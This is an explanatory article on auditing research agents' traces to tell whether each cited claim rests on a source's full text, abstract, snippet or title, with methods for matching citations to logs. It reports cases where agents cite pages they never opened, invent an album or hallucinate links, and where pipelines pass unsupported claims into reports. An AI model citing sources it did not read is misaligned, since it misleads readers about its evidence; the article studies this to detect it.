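# Auditing research agents' logs to find whether each cited claim came from full text, abstract, snippet or title

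## How a research agent finds, reads and cites sources

A research agent is a language model that runs searches, opens web pages and writes a cited report with little human direction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer such agents, often under the name "deep research", and academic groups have released open ones. A user types a question and gets back several pages of prose with links some minutes later. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) put 65 questions about AI research to seven systems. Reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research had a median length of 4,860 words and drew on an average of 39 documents, compared with 1,828 words and about nine documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with a web search tool.

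Here, a claim is one checkable statement in a research agent's report, together with its citation. When the agent cites a paper, it may have seen the full text, the abstract, a few lines of a search result, or only the title. The link looks the same in each case, so the citation isn't reliable evidence that the agent read the paper, though readers tend to treat it that way. To find out what the agent saw, an auditor has to compare the report with the log of the run that produced it.

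### From question to report

Most research agents work in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and issues a tool call, which is a request to a program outside the model. Software called the harness carries out the call and passes the resulting text back to the model. The model then reasons again using that text, and either makes another call or writes its answer.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, published the full specification of one such agent, which searches a fixed collection of about 15 million documents. It has three tools:

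- **Search** takes a query and returns a ranked list, ten results by default. Each result has a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a short extract from the document.
- **Open** takes the number of a result, or a full web address, and returns the text of that page with numbered lines. The call can name a starting line and a number of lines, so one page may reach the model in several pieces.
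- **Find** takes an exact string of characters and returns the places where it occurs in the open page. In one run, a find call for "Founded 1952" on Wikipedia's page about the fashion house Givenchy returned a few lines of the page's fact box.

Other developers call the second tool "fetch", "read" or "visit". Here, "fetch" means any tool call that requests the content of one page or file.

One of the runs that Li and colleagues print took five tool calls. The agent had to identify the writer whom Merriam-Webster, the dictionary publisher, quoted in its Word of the Day for June 27, 2022. It searched for the publisher's name and the date. The first result was titled "Word of the Day: Jingoism", and its snippet gave the date, a brief definition and the start of a note on the word's origin in the Russo-Turkish War. This was enough to identify the word, but the printed part of the snippet names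 no writer. The agent then opened the full page, which was a little over 20 lines long. The name Annie Levin appears in the agent's reasoning only after this step. The agent used the find tool to locate the attribution, looked at the page again to check the date, and answered "Annie Levin" with a stated confidence of 99%.

Most runs are longer. Li and colleagues generated more than 97,000 runs with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The average run made 52.8 tool calls, including 33.6 searches, and the longest made 185 calls. Runs that ended in a correct answer averaged 22.1 searches, 13.4 opens and 2.8 finds. At ten results per search, such a run returns about 220 titles and snippets, counting repeats, but opens at most about 13 pages, so the agent sees most sources only as snippets. The number of different pages opened may be lower, since an agent can open the same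 page more than once, as happened with the dictionary entry.

The loop does not require the agent to open any pages. Li and colleagues also trained a smaller model, the one that had answered the dictionary question, on the successful runs and tested it on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. One question asked for a musician who matched several clues, including a thirty-fifth album on a particular label. The agent made 64 searches and opened no pages. It chose Tyler, The Creator, with 55% confidence, and supported the choice with a thirty-fifth album that does not exist. The right answer was the Ghanaian highlife artist Gyedu-Blay Ambolley, whose discography the agent never reached.

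An agent can also produce a finished document without reading any pages. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the record of a run in which the user wanted a three-month marathon plan for a beginner. The agent ran two searches, read no page, wrote a 6,389-character plan and submitted it. Auditors measure this behavior by the open rate, which is the share of cited links that the agent fetched during the run. The rate varies greatly between systems.

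Agents tend to start writing after they finish retrieving sources. In the main study by Liu and colleagues, 86 runs included both retrieval and a saved draft, and in 84 of them the agent saved its first draft after its last retrieval. When this happens, an auditor's work is easier because there is no need to check which pages the agent retrieved before writing a given sentence. But the agents in that study ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and many of the runs were short. Longer investigations may well mix reading and writing more.

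### How much text the tools return

Agents that can search and read may still receive very different amounts of text. The main harness that Liu and colleagues used returned six results per search, with snippets of 400 characters, and its read tool returned only the first 6,000 characters of a page. That is about a thousand words of English, which in a research paper covers the abstract and part of the introduction but not the methods or results.

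Snippets in commercial systems are similar in size. Singha Roy and colleagues found that the median snippet in the traces of GPT-5.6 Luna was 585 characters, or about a hundred words. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high setting for how much text from search results the model receives, but according to its documentation, the setting does not fix an exact amount.

A fetch can also return only part of a page, or something other than the page. The open tool in *OpenResearcher* shows part of a page at a time, and one entry in a published run covers lines 130 to 173 of a 255-line page. In QUEST, another open research agent, the model never receives the raw page. A second model reads the page and returns an extract and a short summary, selected to fit the goal that QUEST stated for the visit, as Singha Roy and colleagues explain.

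According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, recent versions of the tool let the model write and run code that filters search results before they enter its context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the fetch tool retrieves the full text at an address and extracts text from PDF files. It accepts only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier search or fetch results, so an auditor can usually trace a fetched page back to the result that led to it.

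### What a trace records and a report leaves out

A trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's run, with its tool calls and what they returned. Researchers also call it a log or a trajectory. Li and colleagues define it formally. It begins with the user's question *q*, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the descriptions of the tools. A series of triplets follows,

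(r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), … , (r_T, a_T),

where *r* is the model's reasoning at a step, *a* is the action, usually a tool call, and *o* is the observation, meaning the text that the tool returned. The last step has no observation, because its action a_T is the final answer. The model chooses each new action in the light of everything that came before it.

The observations matter most for an audit. Any passage of a source that reached the agent during the run is in one of the *o* terms. A claim that rests on none of them must have come from the question, the instructions, the model's inference, or model memory, which is information from training that a model can reproduce without retrieving anything. The reasoning is weaker evidence because it can contain fabrications. For example, the agent that named Tyler, The Creator gave an invented album as one of its reasons.

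The finished report usually includes none of this record. A citation from OpenAI's web search tool contains the source's URL and title and the citation's position in the answer. Developers can request a separate list of every URL the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Neither list shows how much text each URL returned. The action log is more useful because it labels each step as a search, a page being opened or a search within a page.

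Anthropic attaches up to 150 characters of the source to each citation, but this extract may not cover the whole claim, as an example in its documentation shows. The user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The search returns the address, title and date of his Wikipedia page, along with a block of encrypted text. The answer says he was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites the page. The attached extract gives his dates of birth and death, then lists his professions until it is cut off. It supports the date but does not mention Petoskey. The town may well be in the encrypted block, but nobody outside Anthropic can read it to check.

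The system prompt in *OpenResearcher* instructs the model to cite the number of a browsing display and the lines within it, so a citation can point to the exact text that the tool returned. Readers need the trace to follow such a citation.

How much an outsider can audit depends on the vendor. Auditors who run an open agent on their own machines can keep all the text it receives. With OpenAI's tool, Singha Roy and colleagues could read the snippets and see which pages the model had opened. With Anthropic's, they could see which pages a search had returned and which ones the model had fetched, but not what the model had read in the search results. Gemini Deep Research gave them only the final report and its links, so they could not measure what it had read.

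### The parts of a paper, and what its public page shows

Many of the sources research agents cite are scientific papers, most of which follow a common order. The title names the subject and sometimes the main finding. The abstract, usually one paragraph of 150 to 300 words, gives the question, the approach and the main result. The body opens with an introduction, followed by a methods section that describes whom or what the researchers studied and how they took and analyzed their measurements. The results section gives the numbers, with tables and figures, and a discussion interprets them. In the limitations, which may be a separate section or part of the discussion, the authors describe what might be wrong with the work and where its findings may not apply. Appendices hold further detail.

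Liu and colleagues' study of marathon plans and other requests is a fair example of how a paper spreads information across its sections. The abstract reports that differences in the final recommendations recurred across the agent models and harnesses tested. The fact that all the tasks were in Chinese appears only in the body, where the limitations section lists it as one reason for caution about generalizing. The 6,000-character limit on page reads is in an appendix table. An agent that read only the abstract could restate the finding correctly but would not know about the language of the tasks or the limit on page reads.

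A paper's public page often contains only the abstract. Many journals charge for the full text but show the title and abstract to everyone. Indexes such as PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical literature, hold a record with the abstract and link elsewhere for the rest. Even a free paper may have separate addresses for the abstract page and the PDF, as on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without charge. Some publishers' sites also block automated visitors and return a login screen or an error message. An agent can therefore follow a link to a paper and get only the abstract, while the trace shows a successful fetch, so the auditor has to look at the returned text.

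### The audit question

For each cited claim in a report, an access audit checks how much of the source the agent had seen when it wrote the claim. The access levels, from lowest to highest, are nothing, title, snippet, abstract, part of the body and full text.

An access audit checks how much of a cited source the agent saw, while a support check tests whether the source backs the claim, regardless of what the agent saw. An agent may fetch a whole paper and still misreport it. It may also reproduce a correct figure from its training and link to a paper it never opened, in which case the claim will pass the support check. Most published evaluations of research agents test support, which requires only the report and its sources, whereas checking access requires the agent's trace.

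Suppose a report says that 30% of the patients in a drug trial dropped out, and cites the trial, but the agent saw only an abstract that gives no dropout figure. The figure did not come from the text the agent retrieved from that source, and a reader using the figure to decide how far to trust the trial cannot tell this from the citation.

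## What counts as full text, abstract, snippet or title access

The auditor assigns each access level by the text that entered the model's context, and not by the page that the agent requested.

| Access level | Text from the source in the model's context |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing, or only a web address |
| Title | The title, perhaps with authors, date or journal |
| Snippet | A short extract that a search tool selected |
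| Abstract | The whole abstract, but nothing from the body |
| Part of the body | Some passages of the body, with others missing |
| Full text | The whole body, from the introduction to the last section |

Appendices need a separate note, since many papers publish them as another file.

Access is cumulative over a run, so an agent that opens the first half of a page and later opens the rest has had the full text. The level for a claim is the access reached, meaning the highest level that the trace shows for the source before the agent wrote the claim. Opening the page afterwards does not change the level for that claim.

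The name of a tool call is a poor guide to the access level. OpenAI's search tool sometimes returns the content of an opened page inside the results of another call. Singha Roy and colleagues estimate that an auditor who counted only the page-open and find actions would miss about three quarters of the opened pages. MS-Agent, an open research system, has a search tool that normally returns a summary and excerpts of each page. But it returns any page shorter than 2,000 characters in full, according to Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* The agent could therefore receive all of a short abstract page without fetching it. If the auditor can't read what a search returned, as with Anthropic's encrypted results, the right label is "unknown", not "none".

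### Hard cases

Some fetches fail. For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to fetch the pages that nine AI search and research products had listed as sources. About 15% of the addresses returned an error because the page was paywalled or unavailable. The auditors used their own page reader, so an agent's fetches may fail more or less often.

A fetch that returns an error leaves the source at its previous level, usually snippet, and so does one that returns a login page, unless that page also shows the title or abstract. A fetch that lands on a paper's public page raises the level only to abstract. Published counts differ in how they treat failures. Singha Roy and colleagues counted only successful fetches for Claude, but for the open agent QUEST they counted every visit the agent issued, including any that came back empty.

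Length limits, such as the 6,000 characters in Liu and colleagues' study, are harder to notice because the call succeeds and the text just stops. In MS-Agent, the model that summarizes web pages reads at most 50,000 characters of each page (about 8,000 words, at six characters a word). In TrajectoryKit, another open system, the limit is 200,000 characters (about 33,000 words). The lower limit covers most of a typical conference paper but may cut off the appendices. The auditor should record such cases as "part of the body" and note where the text stopped, because methods usually come early in a paper and limitations late, so a cut after ten pages is more likely to affect claims about limitations.

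A snippet can come from any part of a document. Search tools tend to pick passages that match the query, so a query about dropout in a drug trial may return the one sentence in the results section that gives the rate. For a claim about dropout, this snippet is better evidence than the abstract, even though it ranks lower in the table, which orders the levels by amount of text. An auditor judging a particular claim therefore needs the snippet's text as well as its label.

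Extracts can also mislead when read without the surrounding sentences. Hirsch and colleagues used a model to test whether the full document supported each extracted snippet. The test flagged as unsupported 6.4% of 110 snippets from MS-Agent and 3.8% of 189 from AI-Q, an Nvidia research system.

Another hard case is a source that the agent knows only through another source's summary. In *Retrievable but Unencountered*, Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias (2026) review how academic libraries measure ebook use. They report a study by Fry in which 12% of the ebooks that one library acquired between 2008 and 2014 recorded any use over 17 months. If an agent reads the review and cites Fry's study for the 12%, it has had the full text of the review but at most the title of the study. It may also miss a qualification. The review's main text gives the 12% without comment, but a later table includes Fry's doubts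 about part of the analysis, which make the corresponding 88% without use an upper bound.

### When another model does the reading

The same problem arises inside research agents when one model reads a page and another writes about it. QUEST's visit tool works this way, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, publish the prompt for the model that does the reading. This model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, receives the page and the agent's goal for the visit and fills in three fields:

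- **Rational** identifies the sections or data that bear on the goal.
- **Evidence** contains the most relevant passages. The prompt asks for the original context as far as possible, even if this takes more than three paragraphs.
- **Summary** is a concise paragraph that also judges how much the page contributes to the goal.

The prompt tells GPT-5-mini not to miss anything important, but the goal determines what is important. If the goal is to find a trial's effect size, a paragraph about patients who left the trial may be left out of the extract, and the agent would have no sign that it exists. Singha Roy and colleagues similarly note that QUEST's high open rate does not mean that the agent reads what it cites. The appropriate label is "part of the body, selected for a goal", with the goal written beside it.

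QUEST also replaces its working history with a structured summary, which GPT-5-mini writes when the context passes a threshold (16,000 tokens, or word fragments, in training). The agent then continues in a fresh context that starts from this summary. Each entry in the summary consists of a claim, its source addresses and a reason for classing it as trusted, untrusted or uncertain. The agent's instructions allow it to use trusted entries in its answer without visiting the source again.

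When QUEST writes its report, its context may hold only one sentence and a URL from a long page. The source still counts as accessed by extract, because the agent had the extract earlier in the run. But an auditor should also record what was in the context at the time of writing, since the agent could no longer check its wording against the extract.

Multi-agent systems put more steps between the source and the writer. Hirsch and colleagues examined AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. In each, a searcher condenses web pages, researcher agents write notes, and an orchestrator produces the final report. AI-Q's orchestrator works from the notes, a plan and a numbered list of source titles and addresses. If it cites a source from that list alone, it has title access, even if a researcher agent saw much more of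 the source.

In one of their examples, a false claim passed through AI-Q into a report. A search service summarized several pages about a new US Space Force office for the region between Earth and the Moon. It added that the office's tracking data would go into joint databases, but none of the pages contained this claim. A researcher agent repeated the claim in its notes with two links, and the orchestrator put it in the report with three links to real articles. The orchestrator reported the researcher's notes accurately and could not have seen the mistake without opening the articles.

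### Whose access counts

There are two reasonable answers to whose access should determine a claim's label. One is the writing model's, because only text in its context can shape the sentence, and a caveat that a researcher agent doesn't pass on can't reach the reader. By this standard, the orchestrator had second-hand notes about the Space Force articles but no direct access to their text.

The other answer is to count what the whole system accessed. The user asked one product for one report, and a product that divides reading from writing resembles an editor who relies on research assistants. If a system processed hundreds of pages, it would be misleading to say it had access only to titles because its last component received a list. On this answer, the system did have access to the Space Force articles, and the fault lies in the summary.

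The choice matters less if little information is lost between the reader and the writer. Hirsch and colleagues measured this on 20 questions. For each question, they sampled up to 10 sentences per agent and checked them against that agent's inputs. In summaries of a single page, 0.9% of the sampled sentences had mistakes in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. In researcher agents' notes, which combine several pages, 46.6% to 70.8% of the sampled sentences had mistakes.

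These rates include missing or incomplete citations, but most of the researcher agents' mistakes were statements that their inputs did not fully support. The rates are approximate because the automatic verdicts matched those of human annotators on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Even so, the gap is wide enough to conclude that a summary of one page is a much better substitute for the page than a note that merges several pages.

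The researchers then changed AI-Q so that its orchestrator received snippets from the sources instead of the notes. On 50 questions, the share of claims that their citations supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and report quality barely changed. The first gain is uncertain because both figures have standard errors of about four percentage points. The second gain is clearer, and suggests that what the writer sees affects the report even when the system has retrieved the same pages.

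An auditor can record both the system's access level and the writer's, for example "system: full text; writer: notes". The two are the same in a single-model agent that receives unfiltered pages. Where they differ, the writer's level is more useful for judging whether a caveat could have reached the report. The system's level is a fairer basis for comparing how much different products retrieve.

### Existing labeling schemes

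In their library review, Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias classified every source they retrieved as full text, abstract and metadata only, or secondary mention inside another source. They limited their claims to what that access supported. When they had only the abstract, they reported what it states and disclosed that they had only the abstract. They did not use a result as evidence if they knew it only from another paper's summary. Their table of unused ebooks therefore contains only four studies, all of which they had read in full.

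An agent could follow the same rule, though it would need another class for partial text. The library review also depends on its authors' account of what they read, whereas an agent's trace lets someone else check.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EGTR-Review*, built a related rule into a system that drafts peer reviews of scientific papers. For each passage of a paper, one of its agents searches scholarly databases, keeps up to three relevant records and assigns one of five labels:

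- Strong Evidence-Supports
- Strong Evidence-Refutes
- Weak Evidence-Metadata Only
- No Evidence
- Non-verifiable Item

The "Metadata Only" label applies when the search found only weak evidence, such as titles, abstracts, years, venues or citation relations. The system then avoids firm factual judgments and writes requests for clarification to the paper's authors. In one example, the paper under review proposed a training method that added a computation before each batch of data. The retrieved evidence was mostly metadata and could not show that the comparison with other methods was unfair. The draft review included a request for running time, memory use and a comparison at equal compute.

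This is a sensible way to handle limited access, but the five labels mix two properties. "Supports" and "Refutes" describe whether the evidence backs a claim, while "Metadata Only" describes how much of the evidence the system has. An abstract that plainly contradicts a claim could be labeled "Refutes" or "Metadata Only", because the definitions don't require the full text for "Supports" or "Refutes". The scheme also puts titles and abstracts in the same class, although an abstract normally reports the main result and a title often does not.

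### Access and support are separate

An access audit avoids this confusion by recording access and support separately. Each claim then falls into one of four groups:

| | The source supports the claim | The source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent saw the relevant text** | A well-founded citation | A misreading, or a claim with the wrong source attached |
| **The agent did not see it** | A correct claim from model memory, inference or another source | An invented or misremembered claim, or an error copied from elsewhere |

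A claim can match a paper that the agent never opened. In a report by AI-Q, the orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food. Two parts of the sentence had no support in the notes and other material the orchestrator had received, but a reader who followed the link would find some of those points on the cited page. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that they came from the model's memory. The model had no text to check its memory against, so the next claim it writes this way may be wrong.

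An agent can also take part of a claim from documents it doesn't cite. An AI-Q researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC's planned $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. It cited a PwC press release that gives the $1 billion but not the percentage. The percentage came from other documents that the agent had seen but didn't cite.

A claim's row can depend on whether the auditor counts the system's access or the writer's. The Space Force claim is unsupported either way, but it belongs in the upper row based on the system's access and in the lower row based on the writer's.

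*DeepTRACE* is an example of a support check that uses only finished answers. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine system configurations and split each answer into statements. They downloaded the text of the listed sources and asked GPT-5 whether each source supported each statement. This gave them two tables of zeros and ones. In the first, *C*, an entry is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*. In the second, *F*, an entry is 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that are also cases of support:

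citation accuracy = Σ C_ij F_ij / Σ C_ij

In their worked example, four of an answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so the answer's citation accuracy is 57%.

GPT-5 Deep Research had the highest accuracy of the deep research products at 79.1%, followed by YouChat at 72.3%, Copilot at 62.1% and Perplexity at 58.0%. The paper gives two figures for Gemini, 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in the text. The judge's verdicts on 100 pairs of statement and source had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels.

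These scores do not measure how much of each source the products had read. An accuracy of 79% could come from an agent that read every source in full and misreported some of them, or from one that saw only snippets and usually guessed correctly. The study also excluded the 15% of sources that its page reader could not load. Some were behind paywalls that may also have blocked the agents, so the check omits sources for which access is especially doubtful. Hirsch and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing claims against the text of the pages the system retrieved, taken from the run's log.

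The difference between access and support also affects training. Part of QUEST's training reward depends on *s_fact*, the share of its citations that the linked page supports, leaving out those that the checking model could not decide. With *s_rubric* as the score for how well the answer meets the requirements of the task, the full reward is

R = 0.75 · s_rubric + 0.25 · s_fact · s_rubric

The checking software retrieves each cited page itself, so a supported citation earns the same credit whether or not the agent visited the page. The formula therefore does not directly reward the agent for reading what it cites.

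### Exposure, reading and use

Even a full-text label shows only that the text was in the model's context (exposure). It does not show that the model took a particular passage into account (reading) or that the claim came from that passage (use).

Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias make similar distinctions for library ebooks. A catalog may display a title, and a person may then notice it, select it and use it. They write this as a chain in which each probability depends on the step before:

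P(rendered) → P(noticed | rendered) → P(selected | noticed) → P(used | selected)

Here "rendered" means the title appeared on a screen. The standard library measures in their review start only after someone has acted on a title, so a book with no recorded use may never have appeared on anyone's screen. Agent traces have the opposite weakness, because a complete trace records what text reached the model but much less about what the model did with it. Showing that a claim came from a particular passage takes further evidence, such as a detail that appears in only one of the retrieved texts.

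The access level is therefore an upper limit on what the agent could have taken directly from a source during the run.

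## Matching a report's citations to the agent's log

To label a claim as coming from full text, abstract, snippet or title, an auditor has to find every place in the log where the agent received text from the cited source. A short program can do much of this. The main difficulties are that one source can appear under several addresses, and that an address doesn't show what text the agent received.

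### The procedure

The auditor starts with the finished report and the complete trace, then works through these steps:

1. List each claim in the report with the links attached to it.
2. Put every link in one standard form, and do the same for every address in the trace, including those in search results. Keep the original address beside the standard one.
3. For each cited source, collect every search, fetch and in-page search that involves it. Match on the standard address first and then on the title, since the agent may have read another copy.
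4. Read the text that each event returned and decide what it was. It may be a snippet, an abstract or a whole paper, or it may be a login page.
5. Drop the events that came after the agent wrote the claim.
6. Put together the remaining text from the source and record the access level of the whole.
7. If nothing matches, record "none". If the log hides the returned text, record "unknown".

Steps 5 and 6 can be written as a formula. Let *w* be the step at which the agent wrote claim *c*, and let *oₜ(s)* be the text from source *s* in the observation at step *t*. Then

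access reached (c, s) = level( o₁(s) ∪ o₂(s) ∪ … ∪ o_{w−1}(s) )

The formula joins the pieces before it assigns a level because access is cumulative. If the agent writes its whole report at the end of the run, *w* is the last step for every claim, so step 5 removes nothing.

The auditor needs to collect and read the log events for each source only once, which saves a lot of work because reports cite the same sources repeatedly. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how the presentation of documents affects an agent's citations, answers had a median of 29 citation markers over six distinct documents. However, one mistake about a source can then mislabel several claims.

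### Putting addresses in one form

Two published procedures cover most of the differences between addresses. Singha Roy and colleagues removed trailing slashes and tracking parameters (codes at the end of an address that record where a visitor came from) and merged the addresses of a paper's arXiv abstract page and PDF. *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025), a study of the pages that three AI search products cite, uses a longer procedure. It puts the host name in lowercase, removes tracking parameters and fragments (the part after a "#"), follows redirects, substitutes the canonical address and removes duplicates. The canonical address is the one that a site's code gives as the page's main address.

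Following redirects also resolves most DOIs, which are permanent identifiers for papers, because a link built from a DOI forwards the reader to the publisher's page.

These rules can merge different sources if an auditor applies them too broadly. Only the host name is safe to put in lowercase, because many servers distinguish capitals in the rest of the address. Some sites put an article's number after the question mark, where tracking codes usually go, so a program that deletes everything there would merge all the site's articles into one source. Redirects can also change between the run and the audit. If a publisher removes several pages and forwards their visitors to its home page, those sources will all get the same standard address, so it is better to follow redirects during the run or soon after it.

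Developers can avoid most of this work by changing how the agent cites. In *CITECHOICE*, the agent cited each document by a handle, a code that stood for one source, so nobody had to compare addresses.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent writes a short report on melatonin for night-shift workers. This is its log, with invented addresses:

| Line | Event | Text returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "melatonin night shift trial" | Titles and short snippets for `journal.example/article/88?utm_source=search` and `preprints.example/abs/417` |
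| 2 | Open `preprints.example/abs/417` | Title, authors and the whole abstract |
| 3 | Open `preprints.example/pdf/417` | The first 6,000 characters, which cover the abstract and part of the introduction |
| 4 | Open `journal.example/article/88` | A login page with the paper's title |
| 5 | Save the report | Confirmation |
| 6 | Open `author.example/melatonin.pdf` | Full text of the journal paper |

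The agent then submits the report without changing it. The report has three links, which the auditor labels as follows:

| Cited link | Matching lines | Access reached |
|---|---|---|
| `doi.example/88`, which redirects to `journal.example/article/88` | 1, 4, 6 | Snippet |
| `preprints.example/pdf/417` | 1, 2, 3 | Part of the body |
| `agency.example/shift-work` | None | None |

The journal paper stays at snippet level because the request on line 4 returned a login page and line 6 came after the agent had saved the report.

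Simpler methods would get this wrong. A program that compared exact addresses would match only the preprint. One that resolved the DOI but counted page opens without reading the text would wrongly count the journal paper as opened because of line 4. One that matched titles but ignored the order of events would record the agent as having read the paper's full text.

### Citations that match nothing

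Most URLs in an agent's log never appear in its report. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents cited between 1.7% and 40.0% of the URLs in their search results, depending on the platform and setting. It is less common for a report to cite a URL that isn't in the log. In the same study, most cited URLs came from the search results, and between less than 1% and 5% came from the model's memory.

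The auditor can use these figures as a rough check on the matching. If 20% of a report's links match nothing in the log, a fault in the standard form or a gap in the log is more likely than the model having invented the links, so the auditor should rule out those two causes first.

Models sometimes invent links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested the links that commercial models and deep research agents gave in answers to two sets of questions. Depending on the model, 5–18% of the links led to no working page, and 3–13% were hallucinated. The study classed dead links that had worked in the past as stale, not hallucinated. For some models, all the dead links were hallucinated. Deep research agents had the highest rates of hallucinated links.

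A trace can often show whether the model invented a link. If a search tool returned the address during the run, the model did not make it up, even if the page has since disappeared. Yet *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* reports hallucinated links among those taken from search results as well as those from model memory. One possible explanation is that some pages had disappeared and were misclassified as invented because only the link was tested.

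*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* proposes letting agents cite only pages they have visited. Every citation would then match a fetch, but the fetch might have returned only an abstract.

### What each provider's log permits

OpenAI's action log omits most of the pages that the model opens, because their text often comes back inside the results of other calls. Singha Roy and colleagues instead counted the headers beginning with "Source: open", which mark opened content wherever it appears. They estimate that 25 opens in the action log correspond to about 100 in the returned text.

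According to OpenAI's documentation, the separate list of consulted addresses is not available for runs made through the older Chat Completions interface. Some entries on the list are live feeds of sports, weather or financial data, so they will not match an ordinary web page.

Two OpenAI settings also affect how much text the model gets and how recent it is. The tool normally limits how much search content it returns during a run, but developers can remove that limit. They can also restrict the tool to cached or indexed copies, which may differ from the pages an auditor later finds online.

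Anthropic encrypts the text of search results, so when a result went straight to the model, an auditor can tell from the log that the model had access to at least the title, but not how much more it read. Counts of successful fetches, like those of Singha Roy and colleagues, therefore leave out anything the model read in search results.

If a developer sends the encrypted blocks back in a later request, the API restores the results to the model's context. An auditor could then prompt the model to quote the results, but the model would generate those quotes itself, so they might contain mistakes.

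In newer versions of the search tool, Claude runs code by default to filter search results. A page can appear in the log even though the code discarded it, so the agent may not have seen even the title. The log links each filtered search to the code run that made it, and the auditor should check that run's output first. Developers can also leave these search results out of the response. A citation to an omitted page would then match nothing in the log, even though the agent had found the page through search.

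Fetches are easier to audit, because the log contains the text of the page or the PDF file, together with the time of retrieval. But the auditor still has to read what came back, for several reasons in Anthropic's documentation:

- A failed fetch still returns a success code, with the error inside the response.
- The tool does not support pages that a browser has to build with JavaScript.
- The tool may return a cached copy that is older than the live page.
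- Newer versions can filter a fetched page before the model sees it.

Developers can also limit the length of fetched content. According to Anthropic, this limit applies to text but not to PDFs, so a long paper may be cut off when fetched as a web page but complete when fetched as a PDF.

An auditor who controls the run can avoid the filtering by making the search tool return results directly and using the older version of the fetch tool. For web pages, the fetched text in the log is then what the model received.

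Gemini Deep Research can search the web, read pages and run code by default, according to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*. But the API gave Singha Roy and colleagues no record of these steps, and an auditor has to label every source in a run without that record "unknown".

*How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API* explains that developers can request summaries of the agent's reasoning and stream them while it works. A summary might mention that the agent looked at a page, but it would not contain the text the agent retrieved.

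Google also lets developers choose the agent's tools and connect outside ones. In principle, an auditor could turn off the built-in search and page-reading tools, supply replacements from a private server and save everything they return. This would produce a proper trace, but the modified agent might search and read differently from the standard product.

### Which way the errors push

Matching errors do more than add noise, because many of them consistently push the access labels up or down.

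Merging the addresses of a paper's abstract page and PDF can overstate how much of the paper an agent retrieved. If an agent opens only the abstract page but cites the PDF, Singha Roy and colleagues would count the link as opened, because they merged the two addresses and counted a page retrieved in any form. This is reasonable for measuring whether agents open what they cite, but a reader could easily take "opened" to mean that the agent had the whole paper. An auditor can avoid this by using the merged address to find the log events and the returned text to set the access level. In the melatonin example, lines 2 and 3 record retrievals of different amounts of the same source.

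Search results that contain page text cause the opposite error, because the agent can see a page's text without fetching the page. Each search in *CITECHOICE* returned five results, each with up to 10,000 characters of page text (about 1,700 words). The page-reading tool in the study by Liu and colleagues returned only 6,000 characters. The *CITECHOICE* protocol describes searches but no fetches, so the open rate for these runs would be zero, even though the agent could have seen many short pages in full.

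The same may be true of Anthropic's encrypted search results. A low fetch count is therefore weaker evidence of limited access for Claude than for an OpenAI model, whose snippets an auditor can read and measure.

Duplicate copies also make an agent appear to have read less of a paper than it did. A paper may be on a preprint server, a journal's site and its author's home page, and an agent may read one copy and cite another. Comparing titles finds many of these cases, but it can overstate what the agent read if the copies differ. An early preprint may lack an analysis that appears in the journal version, so an agent that read only the preprint has not seen that analysis. The auditor should record which version the agent saw.

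Singha Roy and colleagues counted each cited link once per dataset, which is suitable for calculating an overall rate. An audit of individual claims has to count each link separately for each run, because the agent may open a page in one run and cite it from a snippet in the next.

These errors affect providers differently, so some of the difference between two systems' open rates may come from their logs rather than from how much the systems read.

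### Links that fail at audit time

If nobody saved the returned text, the auditor has to download the cited pages again, and many will not load. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models with web search. They tried to download every page the models cited and succeeded for 231,105 of 396,670 distinct addresses (58.3%). Those pages accounted for 63.2% of the citations.

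Many of the other pages were probably still online, since a page that blocks a crawler may still open normally for a person. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites that block crawlers, and the researchers' crawler also obeyed each site's published rules about what crawlers may download. These restrictions probably explain much of the difference between the 41.7% of addresses that Seo and colleagues couldn't retrieve and the 5–18% of links that did not resolve in the study of hallucinated references.

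An auditor's failed download doesn't show that the agent failed to read the page. The search provider may have had an indexed copy, or the site may have added a login page after the run. Without the saved text, the auditor should record the access level as "unknown" rather than "none".

Leaving out the missing pages can bias an audit. Seo and colleagues argue that it makes their error rates conservative, because forums and similar sites are the sources most likely to be problematic. This is plausible for their measure of whether a source suits the question, but less certain for their measure of whether an answer reflects its source accurately, since they could not score the missing pages.

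### Why the returned text matters more than the address

An auditor who has the returned text but not the address can often identify the source from its title or wording, and then record whether the agent saw the full text, abstract, snippet or title. With only the address, the auditor can tell that the agent requested a page, but not whether it received an article, an abstract or an error message.

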